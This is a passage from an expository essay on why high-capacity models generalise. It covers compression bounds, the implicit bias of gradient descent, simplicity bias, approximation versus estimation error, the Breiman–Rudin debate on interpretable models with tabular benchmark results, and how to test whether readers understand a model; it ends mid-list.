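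The team tested models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The descriptions came to about 1 bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per training token. The main term of the bound on the gap is the number of bits per training token times the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is 0.05 × 10.8, or about 0.54 bits per token. Storing each weight in 4 bits, the basis of the previous best bounds, would give 2.2 bits per token. Guessing at random gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so both bounds are informative, though a second term makes each of them looser.

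Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same error, as did larger groups of models with averaged predictions. They caution that part of this saving may come from the extra computation larger models use to rebuild the student. As compute-optimal models grew, their descriptions grew more slowly than their parameter counts, so the guarantee improved. If this trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero.

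When the team trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse, even though training error kept falling. This is a reasonable warning of overfitting, but it may come too early, because the code can only get longer, even when later training erases what the model learned before.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the compression approach to language models trained further on tasks whose answers are checked automatically. The code describes only the change from the original model. As in the other bounds, the guarantee does not depend on how training selected the final model.

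A held-out test still gives a much narrower interval with much less work. The bounds are more useful as explanations, because they link a small gap to something measurable about the trained model, but they do not explain why training finds compressible models.

### Gradient descent as the source

The training algorithm may be one reason high-capacity learning can favour good solutions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys proven results about gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces training error fastest. In linear regression, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point, which is the minimum-norm solution when it starts from zero. In logistic regression, when a linear boundary can separate the two classes, it moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance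 from the boundary to the nearest training case.

The results are weaker for deep networks. For some types, gradient descent approaches a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that point need not even be a local maximum. According to Vardi, the bias in networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, is not well understood. It is also unclear whether known margin-based bounds are tight enough to explain performance with realistic amounts of data.

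Researchers can also measure the bias directly. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats the final weights as the minimum of the training loss plus a hidden penalty. At that minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel. Suppose the loss for a single weight is 10(*w* − 1)² and training stops at *w* = 0.8. The slope of the loss there is −4, so a penalty of (λ/2)*w*², whose slope there is 0.8λ, must have λ = 5. The method recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. It also estimated the similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

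If a model fits its data perfectly under squared error, the slope of the loss is zero and this calculation gives no penalty. The calculation from the final weights therefore cannot be used to explain why training produced one perfect fit rather than another. The team has another version that uses the individual training steps.

### The share of settings that give simple functions

The bias could also come from the architecture. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023) studied this with yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 functions. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network, recorded which function each draw produced, and measured the function's complexity by how well a standard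 method could compress its list of 128 outputs. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

The bias toward simple functions has to be very strong to be useful. Each additional bit of description length roughly doubles the number of functions. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. With a weaker bias, complex functions dominate because there are so many of them.

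The team weakened the bias towards simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. A learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half gets, on average, half of the remaining answers wrong. When the target was simple, networks with the strong bias did much better than networks with the weaker bias, but both did badly when the target was very complex. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, so a mild preference for simplicity is not enough to generalise well. Error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also rose as the distribution of initial weights widened.

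Changing the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions quite well from the random draws and the training data alone, without using gradient descent.

### Replacing the optimiser

A more direct test is to remove gradient descent. In "guess and check", a computer draws random weights until they fit the training data, which is feasible only for very small problems. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies of this method. Chiang and colleagues found that guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with wider networks. Peleg and Hein then identified confounding factors in that experiment,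 and in their own tests guessing did worse, especially in wide networks.

Alexander and colleagues settled the question mathematically for a simpler problem, reconstructing a table of numbers from a few measurements. In their experiments, the table was five by five, every row was a multiple of the same row, and the learner received 15 measurements. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices.

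- As the matrices get wider, the entries of a random product behave more and more like independent random numbers. Fitting the 15 measurements then reveals nothing about the rest of the table, and guessing does no better than ignoring the data.
- As the number of matrices grows, a random product comes closer to having rows that are all multiples of one row. Almost any guess that fits the measurements is then close to the true table.

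The proof for depth assumes a true table of this kind, so the architecture's bias matches the problem. Gradient descent with linear and tanh units did well in both the wide and the deep experiments.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It assumes that a small network, with *w* units in each of *d* layers, can explain the data. The learner uses a large network, with *W* units in each of *D* layers, and picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the *n* training examples. The network's error on new data is then very probably at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring a constant and logarithmic factors.

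The proof builds copies of the small network inside the large one. Strongly negative biases switch off the spare units, so most of the weights attached to those units can take any value without affecting the output. This gives a huge number of good settings. But a setting that predicts badly becomes exponentially less likely to fit all the training cases as their number grows. With enough data, the good settings far outnumber the bad ones that still fit.

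For example, a network with 1,000 units in each of ten layers has about 9 million weights. If a network with ten units in each of three layers explains the data, *wdWD* is 300,000. A few million examples might then be enough for good predictions, even though the larger network has more weights than examples.

The result for noisy labels is much weaker. When a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least about *W* times that share, where *W* is the network's width. For a width of 1,000, this bound is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong, so the theorem largely fails to explain why wide networks tolerate noise.

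The bound also gets worse as *W* increases with *n* fixed, so it is compatible with guessing failing in very wide models. Wilson goes too far in concluding that the biases of stochastic optimisers probably play no major role in how well deep networks generalise. Architecture can be enough when a small network explains the data and examples are plentiful, but some wide models provably need gradient descent or something like it. How much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute in the networks people use in practice is unknown, because nobody can run guess and check at that scale.

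### Does simplicity explain anything?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how many of these accounts use the idea of simplicity. The accounts identify a bias in the learning method, describe it as a preference for simple functions, and assume that this preference leads to good predictions. Classical theorems link good generalisation to simple classes of functions, meaning classes with low capacity. Low norm, smoothness and short descriptions are properties of individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for them.

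Description length also depends on the code used to describe the function, and norm depends on the units of measurement. Recording a patient's body weight in grams instead of kilograms divides its coefficient by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The coefficient then adds less to the norm, so a minimum-norm method will rely on body weight more readily.

The description-length bound looks like a counterexample, since it applies to a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. They are right that the bound does not depend on simplicity in the everyday sense. At most 2^1,000 functions can have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer, and the earlier bound for a class of that size gives the same 8 points. The function has to belong to a small set fixed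 in advance, but that set need not contain anything simple, as the class of two enormous trees shows.

The bound holds despite this objection. If a trained model is compressible under a code chosen beforehand, its generalisation gap is probably small, whether or not the world is simple. We still need to explain why models that fit real data are so compressible.

Wilson plays down the dependence on language because a compiler can translate any programming language into another. A model's description lengths in two languages can therefore differ by at most the length of the compiler, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible for a model trained on billions of tokens. But with 50,000 examples, one extra kilobyte would raise the limit for a 1,000-bit model from 8 points to 25. A contrived enough language could also need a compiler of any length.

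Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simple functions, without endorsing any of them.

The simplicity of the world is a weak explanation for why high-capacity models find good solutions. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. The models' success may be evidence that the world is simple, but explaining their success by that simplicity would then be circular. Even if physical laws are simple, the link between a patient's readings and a later collapse may not be simple in the terms a network uses.

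People may make datasets simple by choosing what to measure, discarding unclear cases and sorting the rest into categories. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where every image belongs to exactly one of ten classes, but less so for internet text, which people mostly collect as they find it. When Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of different kinds of data, the models absorbed more information from text than from images, so text evidently has a lot of learnable structure that no curator put there.

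**The preference suits only some domains.** Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found the usual bias of ReLU networks to be nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. The seven-input experiments fit this view, since a strong preference for simple functions stopped helping when the target was complex.

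The local view has the best evidence, but it means giving up on a general principle. If it is correct, a bias's success on images is no reason to expect it to work on hospital records, so it has to be tested there.

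## When a simpler model predicts worse, and when it does as well

A method that fits only straight lines needs little data to give a stable answer, but if the true relationship is curved, more data will not remove the resulting error. A more flexible method can fit the curve, but it needs more data to do so reliably. Which method predicts better on a given problem depends on whether the error from assuming a straight line is larger than the extra error the flexible method makes when data is limited.

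### Approximation error and estimation error

Let R₀ be the lowest true risk that any function could achieve, *h** the best function in the chosen class, and *ĥ* the function that the method returns. Then

R(*ĥ*) − R₀ = [R(*h**) − R₀] + [R(*ĥ*) − R(*h**)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the extra error from considering only models in the class. The second is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing among those models using a limited sample. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but usually raises the estimation error.

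Suppose an input *x* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the outcome is *y* = *x* + 0.2*x*² plus noise with variance 0.25. Risk here means expected squared error, so no model can have a risk below 0.25. We fit a straight line and a quadratic by least squares.

The quadratic class contains the true curve, so its approximation error is zero. The best straight line is *y* = *x* + 0.067, because *x*² averages 1/3 over this range. The true curve differs from this line by 0.2(*x*² − 1/3). The average of (*x*² − 1/3)² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, so the line's approximation error is 0.04 × 4/45, or about 0.0036.

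The estimation error of least squares is roughly the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of data points *n*. That makes 0.5/*n* for the line and 0.75/*n* for the quadratic. The line predicts better on average as long as the extra 0.25/*n* exceeds 0.0036, which means below about 70 points. (If the inputs are random draws, the crossing point is slightly higher.)

| Data points | Error of the line above 0.25 | Error of the quadratic above 0.25 |
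|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0202 | 0.0250 |
| 70 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |
| 200 | 0.0061 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0001 |

The true relationship is curved, so the straight line is wrong at every sample size. With 30 points it still predicts better than the fitted curve, because estimates of the curvature from so little data are, on average, further from the truth than assuming zero curvature.

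The crossing point is the noise variance divided by the approximation error. With a noise variance of 1, it moves to about 280 points, and with a variance of 0.01, the quadratic predicts better almost as soon as there are enough points to fit it. With the original noise variance but a gentler curve, 0.05*x*² in place of 0.2*x*², the line predicts better up to about 1,100 points.

At 70 points, halving the fitted curvature reduces the error to about 0.0089, lower than that of the model with full curvature or the model with none. Wilson's polynomials with graded penalties use the same effect.

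### What more data cannot fix

A model class is misspecified when it contains no good description of the data-generating process. In the example, the line's error stops falling at 0.0036. With a million points, a standard analysis would estimate the line's two coefficients with tiny margins of error, but the line would still be the wrong curve.

The line's error may be much larger outside the range of the data. At *x* = 3 the line predicts 3.07 and the true average is 4.8, so the squared error is about 3.0, more than 800 times the line's average approximation error inside the range. A quadratic fitted to plenty of data would predict this value accurately, but only because the same formula happens to hold outside the range.

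Misspecified models used in practice can also show patterns that do not exist. Dubova and colleagues give the example of parsimonious models of brain activity, which can indicate oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly in space and time. Longer recordings would not fix this, because the model has the wrong form. In quantitative genetics, models that constrain how traits may vary together can give biased estimates, and they often identify the wrong main directions of variation.

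A wrong model can also mislead people about which data to collect. Dubova and others simulated a community of scientists who used their current, misspecified models to choose the next experiment. Some tried to confirm their models, some to refute them, and others to tell rival models apart. In every setting, scientists who chose experiments at random developed models that predicted better.

An analyst can look for misspecification without knowing the true data-generating process by training a simple model and a more flexible one on increasing shares of the data. If the simple model's held-out error has levelled off while the flexible model's is lower and still falling, approximation error is probably limiting the simple model. If the flexible model's error is higher but the gap is shrinking, the amount of data is limiting the flexible model.

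### Where simple models hold their own

A true constraint simplifies a model without adding approximation error. Suppose the analyst in the example knows that the average outcome is zero at *x* = 0, and so fits *y* = *ax* + *bx*². This model has two coefficients, as the line does, but no approximation error. It predicts better than both the line and the full quadratic at every sample size.

Constraints of this kind usually come from knowledge of the subject. Dubova and colleagues mention assuming that most variables have no effect and that only recent history matters. Initially assuming that an untested drug does nothing will improve predictions if most such drugs do nothing. For aspirin, which has well-known effects throughout the body, a model that includes several side effects may well predict better.

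Simpler models also have an advantage when data are scarce, as the first row of the table shows, but there are other ways to handle the scarcity. Climate scientists, for example, combine the forecasts of dozens of models from different groups rather than choosing one.

Simple models do especially well on some noisy social outcomes. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models predict recidivism (whether someone will reoffend) better than simple models with a few important variables. They say the same of Fragile Families, a study of children's lives in which many researchers jointly tried to predict how the families would fare.

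Noise helps explain such results. With 10,000 points, the line's total error is 0.2536 and the quadratic's is 0.2501, a difference of 1.4%. The average difference between the two would reach twice its standard error only with about 1,100 held-out cases. An analyst with a few hundred could easily conclude that the models were equally good.

A linear model can predict as well as a more complex one even when the relationship isn't linear. Dubova and colleagues point out that people in psychological studies differ in so many unmeasured ways that researchers can often detect only a linear trend in the data, although most psychologists believe the human mind is far more complex.

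### Breiman's conflict and Rudin's reply

In his 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he called this the Occam dilemma. He wrote that linear regression gives a fairly clear picture of how inputs relate to an outcome but usually predicts less well than a neural network. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His own random forests predicted better, but a doctor could not make sense of fifty trees joined together.

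In the same essay, Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which four people give different accounts of one killing. The effect is that, for many datasets, many different models have almost the same error. The models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's make up the Rashomon set. He used the effect to argue against statisticians who claimed to have found the process that generated their data.

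Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. If a great many models are about equally accurate, she argues, some are likely to be simple, so a large Rashomon effect and such a conflict do not generally occur together.

Her main example is a set of credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, with 23 inputs and a label for whether the borrower defaulted. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven methods on these records in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). Boosted trees were right 72.3% of the time, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and logistic regression 73.1%. An interpretable two-layer model came first with 73.8% and a random forest last with 69.7%. Results varied by about two points between test folds, so most of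 these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%.

The models were equally accurate but relied on FICO's external risk estimate to different degrees. Scrambling that feature raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the two-layer model's loss by only 1%.

Rudin also thinks that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. In a linear model, risk must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model (GAM) can fit that shape. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect each curve on its own.

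Breiman's trees came from CART, an algorithm from 1984 that chooses one split at a time. Such a method can miss splits that are useful only in combination. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, splitting on either condition alone may not help, but a tree with four leaves gets every case right. Modern algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole, which would hardly have been possible on the computers of 1984.

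Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), had already objected that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs did equally well on test data. An interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this case was an exception. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, boosting likewise did no better than logistic regression.

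### From noise to a simple model

The argument for why this should happen often has five steps:

1. Randomness in the outcomes makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to another.
2. Training error becomes a poorer guide to the error on new cases, so flexible models overfit more easily.
3. The analyst notices this, for instance by holding out parts of the data in turn, and moves to a less flexible class.
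4. Near-equal models make up a larger share of the smaller class. Semenova (2024), in *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, calls this share the Rashomon ratio.
5. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models.

The last step is geometric. For example, if each model is a point on a line of length 1, and no point is more than 0.05 from a simple model, then every interval of length 0.1 contains at least one simple model. If the good models fill an interval of length 0.35, three such intervals fit inside it with gaps between them, so at least three good models are simple. If the good models fill an interval of length 0.04, they may include no simple model.

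For yes-or-no outcomes, noise also directly narrows the differences in error between models. If noise flips each outcome with probability ρ, a model with error *e* on the original outcomes has an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e* on the noisy ones. With ρ = 0.3, errors of 2% and 7% become 30.8% and 32.8%, so a gap of five percentage points shrinks to two. With squared error, by contrast, extra noise adds the same amount to the error of the line and the quadratic. The line's approximation error stays at 0.0036, but it becomes a smaller share of the total error and is harder to detect.

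Step 3 depends on what the analyst does. Semenova writes that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios through the way practitioners train models. An analyst could keep the large model class and respond to noise by strengthening a ridge penalty or averaging more trees. Simple models might still do well in that case, but this argument would not show it.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 5 that a simple model is always close by. Rudin and colleagues call this assumption reasonable for trees, partly because any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be too large for people to read.

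A small calculation shows how the assumption can fail. Take 21 independent yes-or-no readings, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and let the outcome be the majority answer. Then reverse a fifth of the outcomes at random. A simple count of the readings predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, and so do many weighted sums with slightly different weights, so the Rashomon set is large. A tree with five levels of questions can use only five readings per case, and the best such tree is right about 60% of the time. The problem is noisy and has many good models, including a simple one, the count, but it has no good small tree.

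The argument therefore gives a reason to try several kinds of simple model on noisy data. For sparse trees, people can now check the result directly with TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every small tree whose error plus a penalty for size is close to the best. A display of its output for a well-known dataset on reoffending shows 1,365 such trees.

### Noisy and noise-free problems

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, in which the outcome depends partly on chance as well as on the inputs. In noise-free problems, the inputs fully determine the answer. For example, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She considers computer vision and language noise-free and accepts that very complex networks dominate there, but writes that such networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

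How much of an outcome is noise depends on what people record. A patient's collapse may look random if only heart rate and age are known, but less random once blood tests are available. The new inputs reduce the noise and may also add patterns that a flexible model can learn.

Language also fits badly into the noise-free group. Language models train on a very noisy task, because the text so far rarely determines the next word, yet enormous networks are by far the best at it. They have a great deal of data and a rich structure to learn. The crossing point in the earlier formula depended on both the noise and the approximation error. A complex model can predict better despite heavy noise when the approximation error of simple models is large enough or data are plentiful enough.

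In the ward records, too, the boosted trees of eCARTv5 predicted deterioration better than the logistic regression did, even though deterioration is a noisy outcome. But the regression was an older score, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference.

### Interpretable models compared with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The results show how much the choice of simple model matters, but the study included no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, one loses by using an interpretable model.

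In regression there was a clear order. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that learns its curves by boosting and can add terms for pairs of inputs, came first. Next came three methods:

- symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula;
- an additive neural network;
- polynomial regression with a penalty that removes terms.

Linear regression was in the bottom group. Nearly all the differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant, but the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not. These results support both Breiman's observation that linear models predict badly and Rudin's reply that other interpretable models predict better.

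The results also follow the division between approximation and estimation error. Linear models fell behind on strongly nonlinear data, while nearest neighbours and decision trees did badly on data that were close to linear. Symbolic regression was excellent on small datasets but less competitive on larger ones, where, like the straight line, it was too simple for the amount of data. Longer searches did not help and the formulas stayed very short, so Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's bias towards short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

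Within one family of models, the simpler model sometimes predicted less accurately. Adding polynomial terms to a linear model made it more accurate but produced far more terms to read. Billa and colleagues trained models without one quarter of the range of outcomes, then tested them on that quarter. The polynomial terms made the linear model less reliable in this test, and linear regression with a penalty that removes inputs was more reliable.

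For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking almost disappeared. The EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods overlapped. Ordinary trees, which choose one split at a time, predicted only slightly better than trees from an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree. This goes against Rudin's account of Breiman's trees. The optimised trees were much smaller, which makes them easier to read, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. On these datasets, poor optimisation does not seem to be the main reason single trees predict only moderately well.

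### Interpretable models against the strongest ones

A test of Rudin's claim also needs strong competing models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public leaderboard, on 51 datasets they picked by hand from 1,053. They required real applications and excluded data generated by a fixed formula, so most of these problems should be the noisy kind Rudin has in mind. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 10 datasets out of 11, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

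The strongest entries are now tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that have trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given a new table, they read its labelled rows as examples and predict the rest without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report the ratings of 99 entries, including these:

| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets | 38 classification datasets |
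|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| TabAbax (foundation model) | 1,676 | 2,024 | 1,647 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and averaged | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 1,209 | 1,212 | 1,225 |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 988 | 435 | 1,070 |

Rudin's position looks fairly good when the EBM is compared with ordinary boosted trees. With default settings for all three, the EBM has a rating of 1,192, close to XGBoost's 1,209 and LightGBM's 1,184. Tuned and averaged over several versions, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but the margins are small. On the leaderboard, the best method's error on each dataset was on average 17% lower than LightGBM's and 21% lower than the EBM's.

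The foundation models are a much more serious problem for Rudin's argument. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets, and the best method's error was on average only 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. TabAbax was trained entirely on artificial tables, so its lead over the EBM cannot come from having seen the test data in training. Rudin said in July 2025 that complex networks had made no real progress on noisy problems, but that is now out of date for data of this size and type.

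The gap is also wider when the outcome is a number. LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 89% of the regression datasets but only 66% of the others. Together with Billa and colleagues' results, this suggests that the choice of model matters more for numerical outcomes. But the leaderboard has only 13 regression datasets, and the EBM's rating on them is very uncertain.

These comparisons do not completely rule out Rudin's view. They do not sort datasets by noise, so simple models may still match the best ones on the noisiest datasets. The listed methods also omit the optimised sparse trees and small scorecards she recommends, although the trees did no better than the EBM in Billa and colleagues' tests.

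The foundation models' lead shrinks on harder kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, some of which require predictions for a later period or for groups, such as hospitals, that were absent from the training data. The three foundation models it tested led on small datasets and random splits, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did better on new groups and very large datasets.

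Linear models had an uneven record on the same collection. Cheng and colleagues report that, on its 98 classification datasets, the linear model had almost the same average rank (29.4) as random forests (28.9), both tuned and averaged. On a second average, which gives most weight to top places, the linear model did better, with 16.6 against 22.0. It must therefore have come near the top more often than random forests and also done badly more often, as one would expect of a rigid model that suits some problems very well.

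A complex model can also be partly open to inspection. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changed the last stage of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases, with weights anyone can look up. Accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original model's. A user can see which training cases counted towards a prediction, but a large network still determines which cases are similar.

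Breiman was right that the most accurate model is often complex, and Rudin is right that a good simple model often predicts almost as well. The difference on a particular dataset has to be measured. An analyst can do this by fitting a foundation model or well-tuned boosted trees alongside a GAM, a scorecard and a small tree, and comparing their errors case by case on the same held-out data. A linear model alone is a poor guide to how well simple models in general would do, especially when the outcome is a number.

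## How to judge whether a model is interpretable

People use "interpretable" for at least four different abilities: carrying out a model's calculation by hand, understanding its parts, having a faithful account of it after the fact, and learning about the world from it. A model may give a reader one of these without the others. Statisticians usually call scorecards, small trees and generalised additive models interpretable and large neural networks opaque, but those labels are too coarse for deciding how far to trust a model.

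### What a reader might be able to do

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. It also describes post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a finished model that often don't follow its calculation.

A nurse can simulate MEWS with a pencil. A logistic regression with 97 inputs is hard to simulate, because few people would do 97 multiplications at a bedside. It is still decomposable, because each weight shows how much a change in one input moves the weighted sum. The boosted trees of eCARTv5 are neither simulatable nor decomposable in practice. Staff who want to know why a patient got a high score need a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the readings that raised the score most.

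A post-hoc explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods give plausible-looking explanations for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

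A true explanation may still leave out what the reader needs. Suppose a model raises an alert only when a patient's heart rate is above 120 and their oxygen level is below 90%. If a patient meets both conditions, the fast heart rate contributed to the alert. But a nurse who is told only this will wrongly expect an alert for the next patient, who has a heart rate of 130 and normal oxygen.

Understanding how a model works is different from using it to learn about the real phenomenon. Dubova and colleagues call the first intrinsic interpretability and the second external interpretability. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, similarly separate a model's structure from its connection to existing scientific knowledge, and call that connection explainability. But a model that fits existing knowledge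 may only repeat a field's mistakes, and scientists may learn something new from a model that contradicts what they believed.

Someone can understand a model completely and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the relation between a set's price and the minimum age on its box is positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes features such as the number and weight of the pieces. Suppose, with invented figures, that each piece adds 10 cents to the price, that sets have 40 more pieces for each extra year of age, and that the price falls by $1 a year among sets with the same number of pieces. A regression on age alone then has a slope of +$3 a year (40 × $0.10 − $1). Adding the number of pieces to the regression changes the coefficient on age to −$1.

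Dubova and colleagues conclude that a model often has to be more complex to represent the world faithfully. In this example, however, which model is better depends on the question. Parents wondering whether presents will cost more as their child grows need the +$3, while a collector comparing sets of equal size needs the −$1. Readers have to work out which coefficient fits their question, and they can't do that from the formula alone.

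### Small models that people misread

A very short formula, such as the one-parameter model that can draw an elephant, can be nearly impossible to interpret. Such a model can store the shape in the parameter's digits. The height of the curve at position *k* (0, 1, 2 and so on) is then what remains after moving the parameter's decimal point 2*k* places to the right and dropping the whole-number part.

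| Parameter | Height at 0 | Height at 1 | Height at 2 | Height at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20355065 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.20358065 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The heights in the top row lie almost on a straight line. Raising the parameter by 0.00003 moves one of them by 0.3 and leaves the others nearly unchanged. This model is perfectly simulatable, since a person could easily work out any height. But no useful general rule describes how the curve changes as the parameter rises, and the same is true of the sine waves with infinite capacity.

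People also misread models with a single, easily understood coefficient. In Soyer and Hogarth's experiment (2012), academic economists used a one-variable regression to judge how likely various outcomes were. Many ignored the error term, which describes how far individual outcomes scatter around the regression line, so they overestimated how predictable the outcomes were.

Suppose an outcome equals *x* plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 30, and an analysis of 1,000 cases estimates the slope as 1.00 with a margin of error of 0.06. An *x* of 10 gives a positive outcome only 63% of the time, and a 95% chance requires an *x* of about 49. The small margin of error makes it easy to mistakenly think that an *x* of 10 will almost always be enough. The economists gave more accurate answers when they saw only a graph, so a model's presentation affects how well people read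 it.

Small models can still be very useful to people who must decide quickly. Dubova and colleagues mention small decision trees that have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first, and soldiers make life-and-death decisions at checkpoints. These users have only seconds to work through the whole model, so simulatability matters more than anything except accuracy.

### Large models that people can read

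A courier's price list with a separate price for each of 10,000 postcodes has 10,000 parameters, but any customer can read it, because each parcel involves only one price. Dubova and colleagues make the same point about sparse models, in which only a few parameters respond to any given input. Such a model may be easier to follow than a small dense one, where every parameter responds to many inputs.

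Dividing a model into modules can also make it easier to interpret. A scientist can study the working-memory model one brain area at a time, because how an artificial neuron learns depends on which area it is in. Someone without a scientist's background would see only thousands of neurons.

The right level for interpreting a model depends on the question. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a detailed simulation of the universe based on Newtonian gravity. Nobody could follow all its steps, but physicists know the law behind each one. That law alone does not explain why a galaxy has a particular shape, so physicists often need a separate theory about larger structures.

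Sometimes people can explain why a model works without being able to follow how it reaches its output. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely difficult to interpret. But Gambhir and colleagues point out that its design uses the known fact that parts of a protein lying close together have correlated mutation histories. A biologist can therefore understand why the inputs are informative, though not how the network predicted a particular shape.

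### Scoring a reader's predictions

A feeling of understanding is poor evidence, as the economists' answers show. It is better to ask readers what the model will do and count how often they are right. The questions depend on the ability that matters:

| Ability | Question for the reader | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the calculation | What exact score will this patient get? | Run the model |
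| Understanding the parts | Will the score rise or fall if this weight doubles? | Change the weight and run the model |
| Having a faithful account | Would the alert remain if the oxygen level were normal? | Change the input and run the model |
| Learning about the world | Would more oxygen prevent a collapse? | Study what happens to real patients |

Running the model can never settle the last of these questions, because the model may have learned something false about patients. For the others, the procedure is as follows:

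1. Name the reader and the question. Nobody can test whether eCARTv5 is interpretable in general, but a hospital can test whether its night nurses know which changes in a patient's readings would cancel an alert.
2. Choose inputs that make guessing difficult. If the model raises an alert in one case out of ten, a reader who always answers "no alert" will be right 90% of the time, so use equal numbers of both. Include pairs of cases that differ in only one reading, and cases where the model's output would surprise an experienced nurse.
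3. Give readers the model or its explanation, and collect their predictions before they see any outputs.
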